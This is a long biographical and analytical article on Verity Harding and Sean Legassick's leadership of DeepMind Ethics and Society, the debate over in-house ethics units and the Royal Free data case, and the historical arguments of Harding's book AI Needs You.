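# Verity Harding and Sean Legassick: leading DeepMind Ethics and Society, and after

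## Who Harding and Legassick are, and how their careers ran

Verity Harding, a former British political adviser, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, were the first co-leads of DeepMind Ethics and Society. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company, opened this research unit in October 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Harding later wrote *AI Needs You* (2024), a book about the politics of AI, and now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge.

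### DeepMind and the unit

DeepMind started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research teams, to form Google DeepMind, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. Its researchers have worked on protein folding and cyclone prediction, and it builds Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

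Legassick and Harding (2017) announced the unit in a post, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. Its two aims were to help technologists apply ethics in their daily work and to make it easier for society to foresee and steer the effects of AI. *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (Temperton, 2017), an article in WIRED, reported that the unit had about eight DeepMind employees and six Fellows, who were unpaid outside advisers. The company planned to increase the full-time staff to about 25 within a year. Preparations had taken 18 months, which puts their start in the spring of 2016, the year Harding joined DeepMind.

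The unit was separate from the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. That board had existed since early 2016, but outsiders did not know who sat on it, as Silicon Republic noted in *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017).

### Harding in government

Before working in technology, Harding studied history at Pembroke College, Oxford, from 2003 to 2006 and then won a scholarship to Harvard's graduate school, according to Pembroke's *Why AI Needs You*.

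Until 2013 Harding was a special adviser to Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader and deputy prime minister in the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. Special advisers are political appointees who work for a particular minister and normally leave when the minister does. Unlike permanent civil servants, who work for whichever government is in office and must stay neutral between the parties, they can give party-political advice.

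Harding's brief was home affairs and justice, which in British government includes policing, immigration, counter-terrorism, courts and prisons. Pembroke College lists digital privacy, national security and human rights among her subjects. According to *Verity Harding*, a short biography from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, where she now works, the brief focused on national security.

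The brief in those years included a dispute over the Home Office's draft Communications Data Bill, which opponents called the "snooper's charter". The bill concerned communications data, the record of who contacted whom and when, and would have extended the existing surveillance statute. Computer Weekly's *Lib Dems will block Snoopers’ Charter, says Nick Clegg* described its purpose as making it easier for police and security services to spy on emails, phone calls and internet activity.

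According to an April 2013 article archived by the website News Sniffer, Clegg's office handled the matter badly at first. Activists were angry about the plan, and government figures hastily arranged a conference call to reassure them. The special advisers on the call made things worse by explaining why the change was necessary and missing the civil-liberties objection. As the Home Office's proposals became more concrete, Clegg and his advisers changed course and forced the government to publish the bill in draft, so that a committee of both houses of Parliament could examine it.

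On 25 April 2013 Clegg told a radio audience that the bill was "not going to happen". According to Reidy's *Nick Clegg kills Snooper's Charter* (2013), he thought it was neither workable nor proportionate, and suggested a narrower measure that might include giving each web-enabled device its own IP address so that the police could do their job. The archived article is about the advisers as a group. The episode fell within Harding's brief, but it is not evidence of what she herself argued, on the call or afterwards.

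### Google, then DeepMind

Harding had clearance to join Google by the end of June 2013. Special advisers who wanted to move into business had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which at the time vetted the jobs that ministers and senior officials took after leaving office. ACOBA (2013) advised the government to approve her move subject to conditions, and the government accepted the advice.

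Harding's job at Google UK was public policy manager. Her later biographies tend to omit this title and list the post she went on to hold, head of security policy for Google in Europe. In that post she dealt with online extremism and encryption, according to the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. Encryption again raised the question behind the Communications Data Bill of how far the state may access private communications, but she now worked for a company that carried them.

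DeepMind made Harding its first global head of policy in 2016. She briefed politicians from Barack Obama to Emmanuel Macron on advances in AI and was tasked with mapping out ethical problems and potential risks, as Khalili wrote in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026), an interview for WIRED. Harding told Khalili that her job was to help political leaders understand what the technology would be capable of, and that it rested on the idea that countries would do better to deal with the worrying parts together. Her later objection to calling AI an arms race draws on her memory of how governments and companies talked then.

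How Harding's policy job related to her role in the ethics unit is less clear than her short biographies suggest. When the unit opened, *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (AI Business, 2017) called her a *former* policy manager at DeepMind, implying that she had left one job for the other. Khalili writes that she held the policy role continuously from 2016 to 2020.

Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* gives the name of her DeepMind team as Policy and Partnerships. The college, where she has also held a research post, describes the team as a research and engagement unit that she founded to explore the "real-world impacts" of AI, the same phrase she and Legassick had used in 2017 to announce Ethics and Society. Either the college mistakenly described two teams as one or DeepMind merged them at some point, but the wording alone does not settle which.

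### The Partnership on AI and the OECD

While at DeepMind, Harding also worked in two outside bodies. The first was the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice in AI. Charities and academics joined later. The University of Cambridge, the Bennett School and her speakers' bureau, WSB (in *Verity Harding*), credit her with co-founding the Partnership in their biographies of her, but such biographies usually rely on information from their subject.

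Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft, another of the founding companies, wrote that Verity Harding played a "vital role" in the Partnership's creation and launch. His remark gives some outside support to the claim that she was a founder, and makes it hard to dismiss as a publicist's invention. But it is a testimonial on Harding's own website, so it is not neutral evidence, and playing a vital role is not quite the same as being a founder.

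In May 2018 Harding and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, were co-chairs of the Partnership on AI's working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI. The group brought together 70 representatives of technology companies, universities and civil society, according to the Partnership's *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London* (2018). Jesus College also lists her as the Partnership's treasurer. She did not hold DeepMind's seat on the board as of early 2020, when it passed from Mustafa Suleyman to the researcher Thore Graepel, according to the Partnership's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2020).

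The second body was AIGO, an expert group on AI assembled in 2018 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. The group's purpose, according to the World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD*, was to work out principles that governments could adopt in 2019. The OECD listed Harding as an invited expert and gave her title as co-lead of DeepMind Ethics and Society. The group also included trade union officials and researchers from Harvard and from INRIA, the French computing institute.

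In a 2023 University of Cambridge interview, *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?*, Harding called the result the first intergovernmental standard on AI and noted that the G20 adopted it in 2019. She concluded from this that governments should make better use of existing institutions before starting new ones.

This group preceded the OECD's network of AI experts, though she and her biographers usually call it by that name. The network first met in early 2020, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), so the earlier group did the work on the principles. A Jesus College biography from her time at Cambridge lists her as a current member of the network, and she may well have served in both.

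### Legassick

Little public information is available about Legassick. Temperton called him a technology consultant in October 2017, as did SiliconANGLE in *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). AI Business described him as a policy adviser to DeepMind before the unit opened. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since a consultant can advise a client on policy, but neither SiliconANGLE nor AI Business reported how long he had advised the company or on what.

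Legassick set out his views in the launch post, a joint statement with Harding in which his name comes first. They argued that technology is not neutral in its values and that technologists must answer for the ethical and social effects of what they make. They also wrote that all uses of AI should stay under "meaningful human control". Because the post was a joint statement on a company website, readers can't tell which parts were his, or how far either of them was stating DeepMind's position rather than their own.

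It is not known when or why Legassick left. Harding is one of four people interviewed in *AI for everyone*, a DeepMind podcast episode about the ethics of AI, where her title is given as co-lead. Legassick is not interviewed, but this does not show that he had left, since the producers may have wanted only one person from the unit.

### When Harding left DeepMind

Khalili says Harding's policy role ended in 2020, while WSB says 2021. Jesus College's biography describes her as on secondment from DeepMind, meaning that DeepMind still employed her while she worked elsewhere temporarily. The same biography refers to her policy post in the past tense and mentions her research at Cambridge's Bennett Institute, where she became an affiliated researcher in 2022. The University of Cambridge credits her with a decade at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. Ten full years from the summer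 of 2013 would run to 2023, though "a decade" may well be a round figure.

All of this fits if Harding gave up the policy job in 2020 or 2021, remained a DeepMind employee while she did research at Cambridge, and left the company in 2022 or a little later. This sequence is a plausible reconstruction. The OECD's *Jennifer Bernal*, an undated profile, lists Bernal as DeepMind's acting head of Policy and Partnerships, the team Harding had led. An acting head could have been covering for a colleague on secondment or filling a vacancy, so the title doesn't help date these changes. Harding founded her consultancy, Formation Advisory, in 2022, but it is uncertain whether the secondment had ended by then.

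Neither Harding nor DeepMind is known to have publicly explained her departure. She has since become a critic of the industry, and in 2026 she told Khalili that the major AI companies are complicit in the shift from talk of collaboration to talk of competition. She said this years after leaving, so it would be a mistake to treat it as her reason for going.

### What she does now

Harding directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the Bennett School of Public Policy, formerly the Bennett Institute. She is a trustee of the King's Trust, a British charity for young people, and has served on the Cabinet Office's Digital Advisory Board, whose independent experts advise the British government on digital services and data. She also gives paid talks through WSB, including one against treating AI as an arms race.

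Alongside the university post she runs Formation Advisory, which Pembroke College describes as a technology consultancy that supports businesses with their transition to AI. The Bennett School says she advises "the world's leading CEOs and public figures" on AI strategy. She therefore takes fees from chief executives for advice on AI while directing an academic project on its politics. The school discloses both roles in the same sentence of her biography but does not name the clients, so readers of her work on AI policy cannot tell from the biography whether any of them are AI companies.

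## Could a company's own ethics unit be independent?

In their launch post of 3 October 2017, Legassick and Harding argued that research was needed to work out what meaningful human control of AI meant in practice. Since they did not regard technology as value neutral, they wanted that research to serve both the engineers who build AI and the society it affects.

This argument gives a company a reason to keep ethicists close to its engineers. Developers make many decisions about a system, such as what data it learns from, long before outsiders can see it, and a colleague can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. The co-leads did not claim that DeepMind could do all the work itself. They praised outside researchers such as Julia Angwin, who had studied racism in criminal justice algorithms, and planned to fund research as well as conduct it. They also hoped to challenge assumptions,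 "including our own". But the post proposed a research group with no stated authority to inspect or stop DeepMind's products, and many critics wanted an overseer.

### How DeepMind set up the unit

DeepMind said it would publish all of the unit's research openly, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. It also published five principles, drawn up with the Fellows, other academics and civil society, which required the research to be socially beneficial, rigorous, transparent, interdisciplinary and collaborative. TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) reported that transparency extended to funding arrangements.

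The six Fellows included the economist Diane Coyle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate change expert Christiana Figueres. Their role was to provide oversight, feedback and guidance, according to BrainStation's *DeepMind’s New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics*. DeepMind did not pay them and they signed no confidentiality agreements, so they could disagree with the company publicly without losing a salary or breaking a contract. But this arrangement gave them no power over the company's decisions. The lack of confidentiality agreements may also have limited what they saw, since companies are reluctant to share commercial secrets with people who are free to repeat them.

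According to International Business Times UK, the unit had six research themes, including privacy, the economic impact of automation, the management of AI risks, and AI morality and values. Quartz expected it to study algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons, and counted nine partner institutions.

### The doubts and DeepMind's replies

Critics worried that DeepMind was hiring the people who might otherwise scrutinise it. An ethicist employed by the company has less freedom to criticise it, and each one it hires leaves one fewer outside. According to Science Trends, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said the company was trying to surround its engineers and researchers with insightful perspectives. That is a good reason to employ ethicists, but the engineers could gain good advice while the public lost independent critics. A staff of eight, or even the planned 25, would probably still have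 left enough ethicists outside the company to scrutinise it. DeepMind's grants to outside researchers could have affected the independence of more people than its hiring did.

Silicon Republic reported that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch had asked how a company that hoped to profit from AI could ensure that the ethics research it paid for was impartial. Part of DeepMind's answer was to give universities grants without conditions, which its web page on safety and ethics, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, calls "unrestricted". The funder cannot dictate how researchers use such a grant, but researchers still have an incentive to stay on good terms with a company that may give them more. DeepMind's promise of openness also did not oblige it to publish the amounts, so outsiders could not tell whether an institute relied on DeepMind for a small part of its income or for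 most of it.

The separate ethics board was easier to criticize, because DeepMind declined to say who sat on it or what they discussed, according to VentureBeat. Lomas wanted the company to name the members, or at least to explain why it would not. Suleyman told WIRED that the board dealt with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Quartz described this as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. Suleyman's answer explains why the board might not have examined a hospital app, but it does not explain the secrecy. If anything, a board working on such distant questions should have had fewer commercial secrets to protect.

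Quartz also said that large technology companies had spent a year making a show of ethics while producing little of value. It gave the example of the Partnership on AI, which it said had done little since May 2017 except retweet its board members. The Partnership was still new at the time, and the working group that Harding co-chaired did not start until May 2018.

### The Royal Free case

The critics had a recent reason for distrust. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was working with the trust's clinicians on Streams, an app that checked test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerted the right clinician by phone. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, later wrote in *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit* that patients did not know about the arrangement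 or consent to it, and that the trust gave them no chance to opt out.

In July 2017 the regulator ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had to sign an undertaking to bring its practices into line with the law, according to the regulator's announcement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017).

The ruling was against the trust. In DeepMind's reply, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) stressed that the company had been only a "data processor", meaning that it handled the records on the trust's instructions. But they also admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data, and had treated Streams as a tool for clinicians when it should also have answered to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," they wrote. They pointed to a more detailed contract with the trust, the publication of later contracts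 with other hospitals, and a panel of nine independent reviewers for DeepMind's health work. By their account, DeepMind had invited the reviewers long before any criticism from regulators or the press.

Silicon Republic reported that many people criticised DeepMind for opening an ethics unit only months after the ruling. Preparations had started more than a year before it, so the timing proves little. But those preparations overlapped with New Scientist's 2016 investigation of the data deal, so concern about the company's reputation could still have played a part.

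Quartz made the more serious criticism that there was no sign the unit would look at DeepMind's own work. The health reviewers had a specific part of the business to examine and were due to publish what they found, but DeepMind gave the ethics unit no comparable duty in its launch post.

In November 2018, while the ethics unit was still running, DeepMind announced that Google would take control of its Streams app. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company, and MIT Technology Review said it was weakening that commitment. The hospitals still controlled the data, so the move did not in itself entitle Google to use patients' records for its own purposes. But DeepMind's reassurances had rested partly on its separation from Google, which a reorganisation could remove. There is no public record of what the ethics unit advised, or whether anyone asked it.

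### What the unit produced

The unit's public events are the best-documented part of its work. In 2018 DeepMind funded a citizens' jury run by the RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a British charity. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear from experts, discuss a question and try to agree on an answer. Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales spent four days considering when, if ever, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. These are computer systems that make decisions about people or businesses, or inform the humans who do.

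The jurors looked at recruitment, health care and policing. According to the RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology* (October 2019), they wanted organisations to explain particular decisions and give people a right of appeal. They also wanted independent, external audits, which an in-house ethics unit could not provide. They broadly supported automated decision systems in the NHS, but feared that data collected for training might be used for other purposes, such as deciding insurance claims. In a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults conducted alongside the jury, 60 per cent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice.

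These findings were inconvenient for an AI company with hospital contracts, which lends some support to the charity's account of its independence. The RSA said that it kept editorial control and that an independent advisory group checked the jury's materials. It also said in its final report that DeepMind commissioned the jury but had no part in devising or delivering it. These assurances all come from the organisation that DeepMind paid. The exercise was limited mainly by its subject, because the jurors considered automated decisions in general and did not assess DeepMind's own products. No public evidence has emerged that the company changed any of those products in response.

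DeepMind also supported a series of public lectures at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. The Royal Society announced the series the day after the launch post, saying it would cover how AI may affect people's lives and how companies and public institutions should respond (Royal Society, 2017). The public needed a basic explanation, since an earlier study had found that only one in ten people in the UK recognised the term "machine learning" (Royal Society, *You and AI*). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave the opening lecture in April 2018, on the history and capabilities of AI and its use in science. As the head of a leading laboratory he was an obvious choice, but his company was also supporting the series, whereas the RSA had kept its funder at a greater distance.

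The unit's own publications are harder to identify. International Business Times reported that its first papers were due in early 2018. DeepMind's web page on its safety and ethics work mentions public discussions, citizens' juries and university grants under the unit's name, but no papers. The page is short and is not presented as a full list, so the unit may well have published some.

No published headcount shows that the staff ever reached 25. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) still billed Harding as co-lead that September, so the unit outlasted the one-year deadline for reaching that number. *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in the online directory Civic Tech Field Guide, now marks the unit as "put to rest" but does not say when it closed.

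No DeepMind decision can be traced publicly to the unit. The company signed pledges against using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons, a subject the unit had planned to study, but it does not credit the unit with that choice. The evidence that an individual ethicist can affect a product is better. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of work by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. The article does not connect this to the unit.

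If an ethicist talks a team out of a bad idea early, outsiders may see no sign of it, so the lack of a known example does not prove that the unit had no effect. But without an example, the public had to take any effect on trust, which was a weakness in a unit that had promised transparency.

### Later events at Google

In April 2024 Google moved some of its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind so they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 it was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

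The change was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

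In 2024 Google treated closeness to the model builders as an advantage, which supports the concern about access. The move has some merit, because a team outside DeepMind does not answer to the managers whose models it assesses. But a department that lobbies governments has its own reasons to prefer favorable assessments. Google also moved the team even though it was more than three times as large as the ethics unit was ever meant to be.

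The Fellows' freedom to speak in 2017 also looks more valuable in light of later complaints. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say.

Military work has caused a more open conflict. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 over the company's military contracts, and Fortune (2026) described a wider employee revolt over defence work. The contracts alone do not show that DeepMind broke its earlier pledge, which covered lethal autonomous weapons and not all military uses of AI. But as Turner's resignation shows, staff who lose such an argument can object or leave, but cannot make the company change course. A regulator has legal powers that staff lack, and in the Royal Free case the Information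 Commissioner obtained a formal commitment to change. In her later work, Harding argues for more public control of this sort.

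## The argument of AI Needs You

Harding argues for public control of AI in *AI Needs You* (2024). She writes that democratic societies have shaped powerful technologies before and can shape AI too, so they should not leave its direction to the people who build it.

Harding begins from the claim that all technology is political. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, she explains that politics and culture decide whose work gets funded and how a society receives and regulates the results. She and Legassick had made a similar point in 2017 about the duties of technologists, but in the book she uses it to argue that everyone else should have a say.

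Harding draws four principles for AI from the histories of the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, and rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. According to Princeton University Press, her publisher, AI should be peaceful in its intent, embrace limitations, serve purpose rather than profit, and rest on the trust of society. The principles roughly match her four historical chapters, two of which cover the internet, one before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and one after.

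### Space and the 1967 treaty

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union competed for dominance in space, where advances in rockets and satellites were also useful for missiles and spying. Yet in 1967 both joined the United Nations Outer Space Treaty. It made space the province of all mankind, barred countries from claiming territory there, and banned nuclear weapons from orbit and the moon, though it did not ban conventional weapons from orbit.

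Harding gives much of the credit to Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, who in her view balanced national defence against ideals of cooperation. She concludes that political leaders can restrain a technology even while their countries are enemies. She applies this to lethal autonomous weapons, which, as Ruth Aylett explained in her Morning Star review, can select and attack targets without a human decision. Harding argues that rivals can agree on these weapons now because they were able to agree on space at the height of the Cold War.

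Reviewers doubted that conditions today are as good as they were in the 1960s. Aylett pointed out that only two fairly stable powers could reach space then. Kirkus Reviews described Russia as unwilling to discuss anything and China as determined to dominate AI. Harding answers that the 1960s were also unstable and dangerous, with a real threat of nuclear war, and the two sides still compromised.

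That answer does not address an objection from Mike Williams, a canon at Exeter Cathedral, who argued in *Book Review* that AI is much harder to regulate than space because companies rather than states are driving it. The governments that signed the 1967 treaty controlled the rockets it restricted, but a government that signed an AI treaty would have to make private companies obey it. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because armies buy them and a government can decide not to buy them.

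### The Warnock committee

IVF means fertilising an egg outside the body, then placing the embryo in the womb. Louise Brown, born in England in 1978, was the first baby conceived this way. According to a review essay by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, Harding sees the arguments that followed as the closest match to present worries about AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) quotes her on the fears of the time, which were about corporate influence, an unknown future and "what it means to be human".

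In June 1982 the British health department asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee that would consider the social, ethical and legal implications of the new techniques and recommend policies and safeguards. Warnock had almost no scientific knowledge of the field, according to *Infertility*, a chapter on her work (Graham, 2021). She relied on Anne McLaren, who ran a Medical Research Council unit on mammalian development and taught the other members how an embryo grows.

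The committee also included a gynaecologist, a former editor of the journal *Nature*, a psychiatrist, two social workers and a family doctor who wrote an advice column. John Marshall, a Catholic neurologist, opposed research on embryos. Some philosophers, including Peter Singer, thought that such committees should consist entirely of experts in ethics. Warnock disagreed, and did not believe her training gave her a privileged position to make moral judgements.

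About 400 submissions arrived, from groups as different as Action for Lesbian Parents and the Yorkshire Pro-Life Coordinating Committee. Warnock found them so repetitive that she struggled to stay awake. Oral evidence was more useful because members could question the witnesses. One member, David Davies, also discussed the issues with Women's Institutes and young people on training programmes near his home in Devon.

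On each subject, Warnock asked the committee whether a practice was morally wrong and, if so, whether the law should prevent it. A practice could be wrong and still be a bad target for a law. For example, artificial insemination with donated sperm takes little skill, so the state could enforce a ban only by encouraging people to inform on each other, which most people would also object to.

Embryo research was one of the two most divisive subjects, along with surrogacy. IVF failed about two times in three, and most medical authorities wanted to improve it by studying embryos left over from treatment. The Catholic Church and the Chief Rabbi thought such research immoral. On 9 November 1983 the committee discussed a paper by McLaren called "Where to draw the line". She explained that at 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, a group of cells from which the central nervous system eventually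 forms. She argued that an embryo could not feel pain before then.

The committee accepted 14 days as the limit. It chose to count days from fertilisation because people could argue about whether an embryo had reached a given stage of development. The geneticist David Galton called the limit arbitrary. Warnock replied that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary too, and that what matters is whether people accept it.

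The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote "appropriate" and "inappropriate" in her drafts where Warnock would have written "right" and "wrong". Warnock hated this at first, but came to think that people who lost the argument would accept a law more easily if nobody had told them they were immoral.

Even so, the members never fully agreed. Marshall and the two social workers signed a minority report against all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specifically for research. On surrogacy, Warnock later felt she had pushed the majority into her own view and that the minority had been right. The 14-day limit was a compromise that some members still thought immoral, so a committee on AI might not need to settle every moral argument before recommending a rule.

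The committee delivered its report in July 1984. It recommended an independent licensing authority with a lay chair and a majority of lay members. Bishops and senior lawyers attacked the report in the House of Lords that October. The government did not publish its proposals for consultation until 1987 or introduce a bill until November 1989. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, eight years after Warnock's appointment and twelve after Brown's birth.

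Opinion shifted during the delay. Warnock helped draft a questionnaire for a women's magazine, and readers' answers suggested popular support for the report. By December 1989 many peers had changed their minds. The Archbishop of York, who had trained as a biologist, suggested that an embryo gains moral value gradually as it develops. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, also changed her position, according to *Technological Past and Present*, a review of Harding's book by the library WPL.

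Britain still follows the 14-day limit, as the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab* notes. Harding credits the result to careful boundaries and the pursuit of consensus. She answers the claim that regulation kills innovation by arguing that clear rules encouraged investment in British life sciences. The case supports her principle of purpose over profit less well. The committee wanted the National Health Service to provide enough treatment that couples would not have to pay for it, but private clinics came to dominate.

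### A similar process for AI

Dido Harding (2026), a Conservative peer and not the book's author, has since proposed something close to this. In *AI Systems*, a House of Lords debate, she asked the government to consider a Warnock-style inquiry into artificial general intelligence. She said that the government's AI Security Institute studied what models do, but that nobody had the job of asking what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out a moral framework and then a legal one. In another Lords exchange where a peer raised Warnock, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government said existing regulators already covered most AI systems, and the minister would not speculate about new legislation.

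Such a committee would first have to decide what it was regulating. Warnock dealt with one branch of medicine, but AI includes chatbots, hospital software and weapons. The committee would then have to decide whether each use was wrong and whether a law against it would do more harm than good. A ban on running certain models at home, for instance, might require the state to inspect people's computers, much as a ban on donor insemination would have required informers.

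The committee would also need limits as easy to check as a number of days. It could forbid particular uses, such as identifying faces in a crowd, or restrict the computing power developers use to train a model. Computing power is measurable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it, so a fixed limit would soon be out of date. Finally, someone would have to issue licences and decide what to do about companies based abroad.

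An equivalent of McLaren would be hard to find, because she worked for a publicly funded research body and most leading AI researchers work for companies. Chesterman writes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022, and that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. The people best able to advise the public would often have an employer with a stake in the answer, a problem DeepMind's ethics unit also had.

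There are other reasons to doubt the comparison. Williams questioned whether one country's experience could guide a global industry, and whether there would be as much time to regulate AI as there was for IVF. Chesterman noted that fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, helping people have a child, which made the limits easier to debate. Inspectors can also visit fertility clinics, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. And the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists at first because, as Baroness Harding told the Lords, they could then keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. Many limits on AI would stop companies from doing things they already do or are spending heavily to achieve. In 2021, according to Chesterman, the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone.

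But some regulation of IVF came quickly. Parliament passed a law on commercial surrogacy in 1985, the year after the report, and Graham writes that an interim licensing authority started very quickly. A government could likewise regulate AI with a few narrow rules first and a general law later. British rules also had influence abroad. According to Westminster Brief, a peer in a separate Lords debate credited Warnock's committee with helping to set a global standard. But other countries could ignore that standard, and they would have a stronger commercial reason to ignore one for AI.

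Harding accepts that time is short. She describes a dinner at which Gerald Butts, a former aide to the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, spoke of the need to get AI policy right "before it's too late". A precedent that took twelve years is therefore awkward for her, even if parts of it moved faster.

### The internet before and after 2001

Harding describes how politicians, business leaders and engineers managed to work together on the early internet. Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, is a leading figure in her account. She pays particular attention to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. Governments, companies and technical experts all take part in its work, and it later became independent of the US government. Harding admires what she calls "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms".

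She suggests ICANN as a possible model for governing AI internationally. Sue Halpern, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, noted that the fit is imperfect, since private companies own AI systems and such a body could not enforce its decisions as a government can. It might still settle some basic rules. Aylett and Chesterman objected that ICANN deals only with internet names and addresses, not with what people do online. Its members also have a strong reason to cooperate, because the internet works badly if networks disagree about addresses. But an AI company that accepts a limit may lose business to one that does not.

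Harding presents the years after 11 September 2001 as a warning. Governments expanded surveillance, and companies built businesses on collecting personal data. In 2013 the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how far democracies had gone in monitoring digital communications. Harding, who had worked on these questions in government and at Google, argues that companies are now building AI amid "shattered trust" between citizens, governments and corporations.

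As an example of what this can lead to, she describes a concert in New York in 2022. Facial recognition software identified a woman who had come with her young daughter as a lawyer involved in a case against the venue's owner, and the venue refused her entry, according to Good Reading's *AI Needs You by Verity Harding* (2024). The software made it easy for the company to exclude an opponent in a private dispute, with no law enforcement or national emergency involved.

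### What Harding proposes

Harding's most immediate proposal is to limit surveillance. She writes that democracies could set an example by deciding how they will not use AI, and could make quick progress by cracking down on AI-enabled surveillance. Mike Scialom, in a review syndicated by Nordot, thought this unrealistic, citing her own observation that such surveillance is legal in most places and that governments and private clients want it. That is why a law is necessary, but Scialom is right that it also makes quick progress less likely.

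She also wants the United States to lead on international rules, since it leads in the technology. Her more modest advice to citizens is to write to their elected representatives, talk to their children's schools about the technology used there, and join a union. In her own summary of the book, she asks readers to decide what they want from AI and to express an opinion. She is comfortable with AI that recommends a television programme, for example, but would be much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer.

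Aylett complained that the book never mentions the labour movement as a means of democratic involvement. This seems overstated, since Scialom reports that the book advises people to join a union, although that advice is not a plan for what unions should do.

### The paperback and the reviews

A paperback came out on 2 September 2025 with a new foreword by Harding, listed in the contents as a preface, according to Ingram Academic's *AI Needs You* (2025). The publisher does not describe the foreword, but the chapter titles and the four principles are the same as in 2024. Harding also went through those principles in a later interview, BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, so there is no sign that she has abandoned any of them.

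Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote the most enthusiastic detailed review. On Goodreads in March 2024, he called the book "truly additive" in a debate that already felt old. He thought Harding was good at showing the worse paths societies might have taken, and that she acknowledged the limits of her comparisons. He also observed that she was committed to a process rather than any specific policy.

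Furman had endorsed the book for its publisher, as had several people with ties to Harding, including Nick Clegg, her former boss and by then an executive at Meta, and Diane Coyle, a former Fellow of the DeepMind unit. Coyle also interviewed Harding at *AI Needs You* (2024), a launch event held by the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. Reviewers without such obvious ties also found the histories well told. Many were less satisfied with what the book offers on AI, and several Goodreads readers complained that it says very little about it.

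Harding's choice of cases is a more serious problem. One reader wanted more examples of governments getting policy wrong. The chapter on surveillance is partly such an example, but the other three are mainly successes. Chesterman reviewed the book alongside Waqar Zaidi's history of failed attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Harding's three successes are enough to answer people who think democracies cannot shape a technology, but they don't show how often such efforts succeed.

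Chesterman also noticed a tension between the book's title and its contents. Harding appeals to ordinary citizens, but the decisive figures in her histories are often presidents, a prime minister, a senator and Warnock. The public played a larger part in the IVF case than this suggests, because signs of popular support helped the committee's report, but citizens were still responding to proposals that a government had asked for.

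Scialom went further and argued that the AI industry wants people's data but does not care about their opinions, and that politicians barely listen to them. Halpern, who found Harding "perhaps a bit too" hopeful, gave some evidence for this view. More than 70 per cent of Americans in a November 2023 survey wanted standards to test AI for safety, yet she judged that public concern could not overcome corporate money. Her account of the European Union's AI Act is more encouraging for Harding, because the EU passed a binding law even though technology companies spent over 100 million euros in a single year trying to make its rules voluntary.

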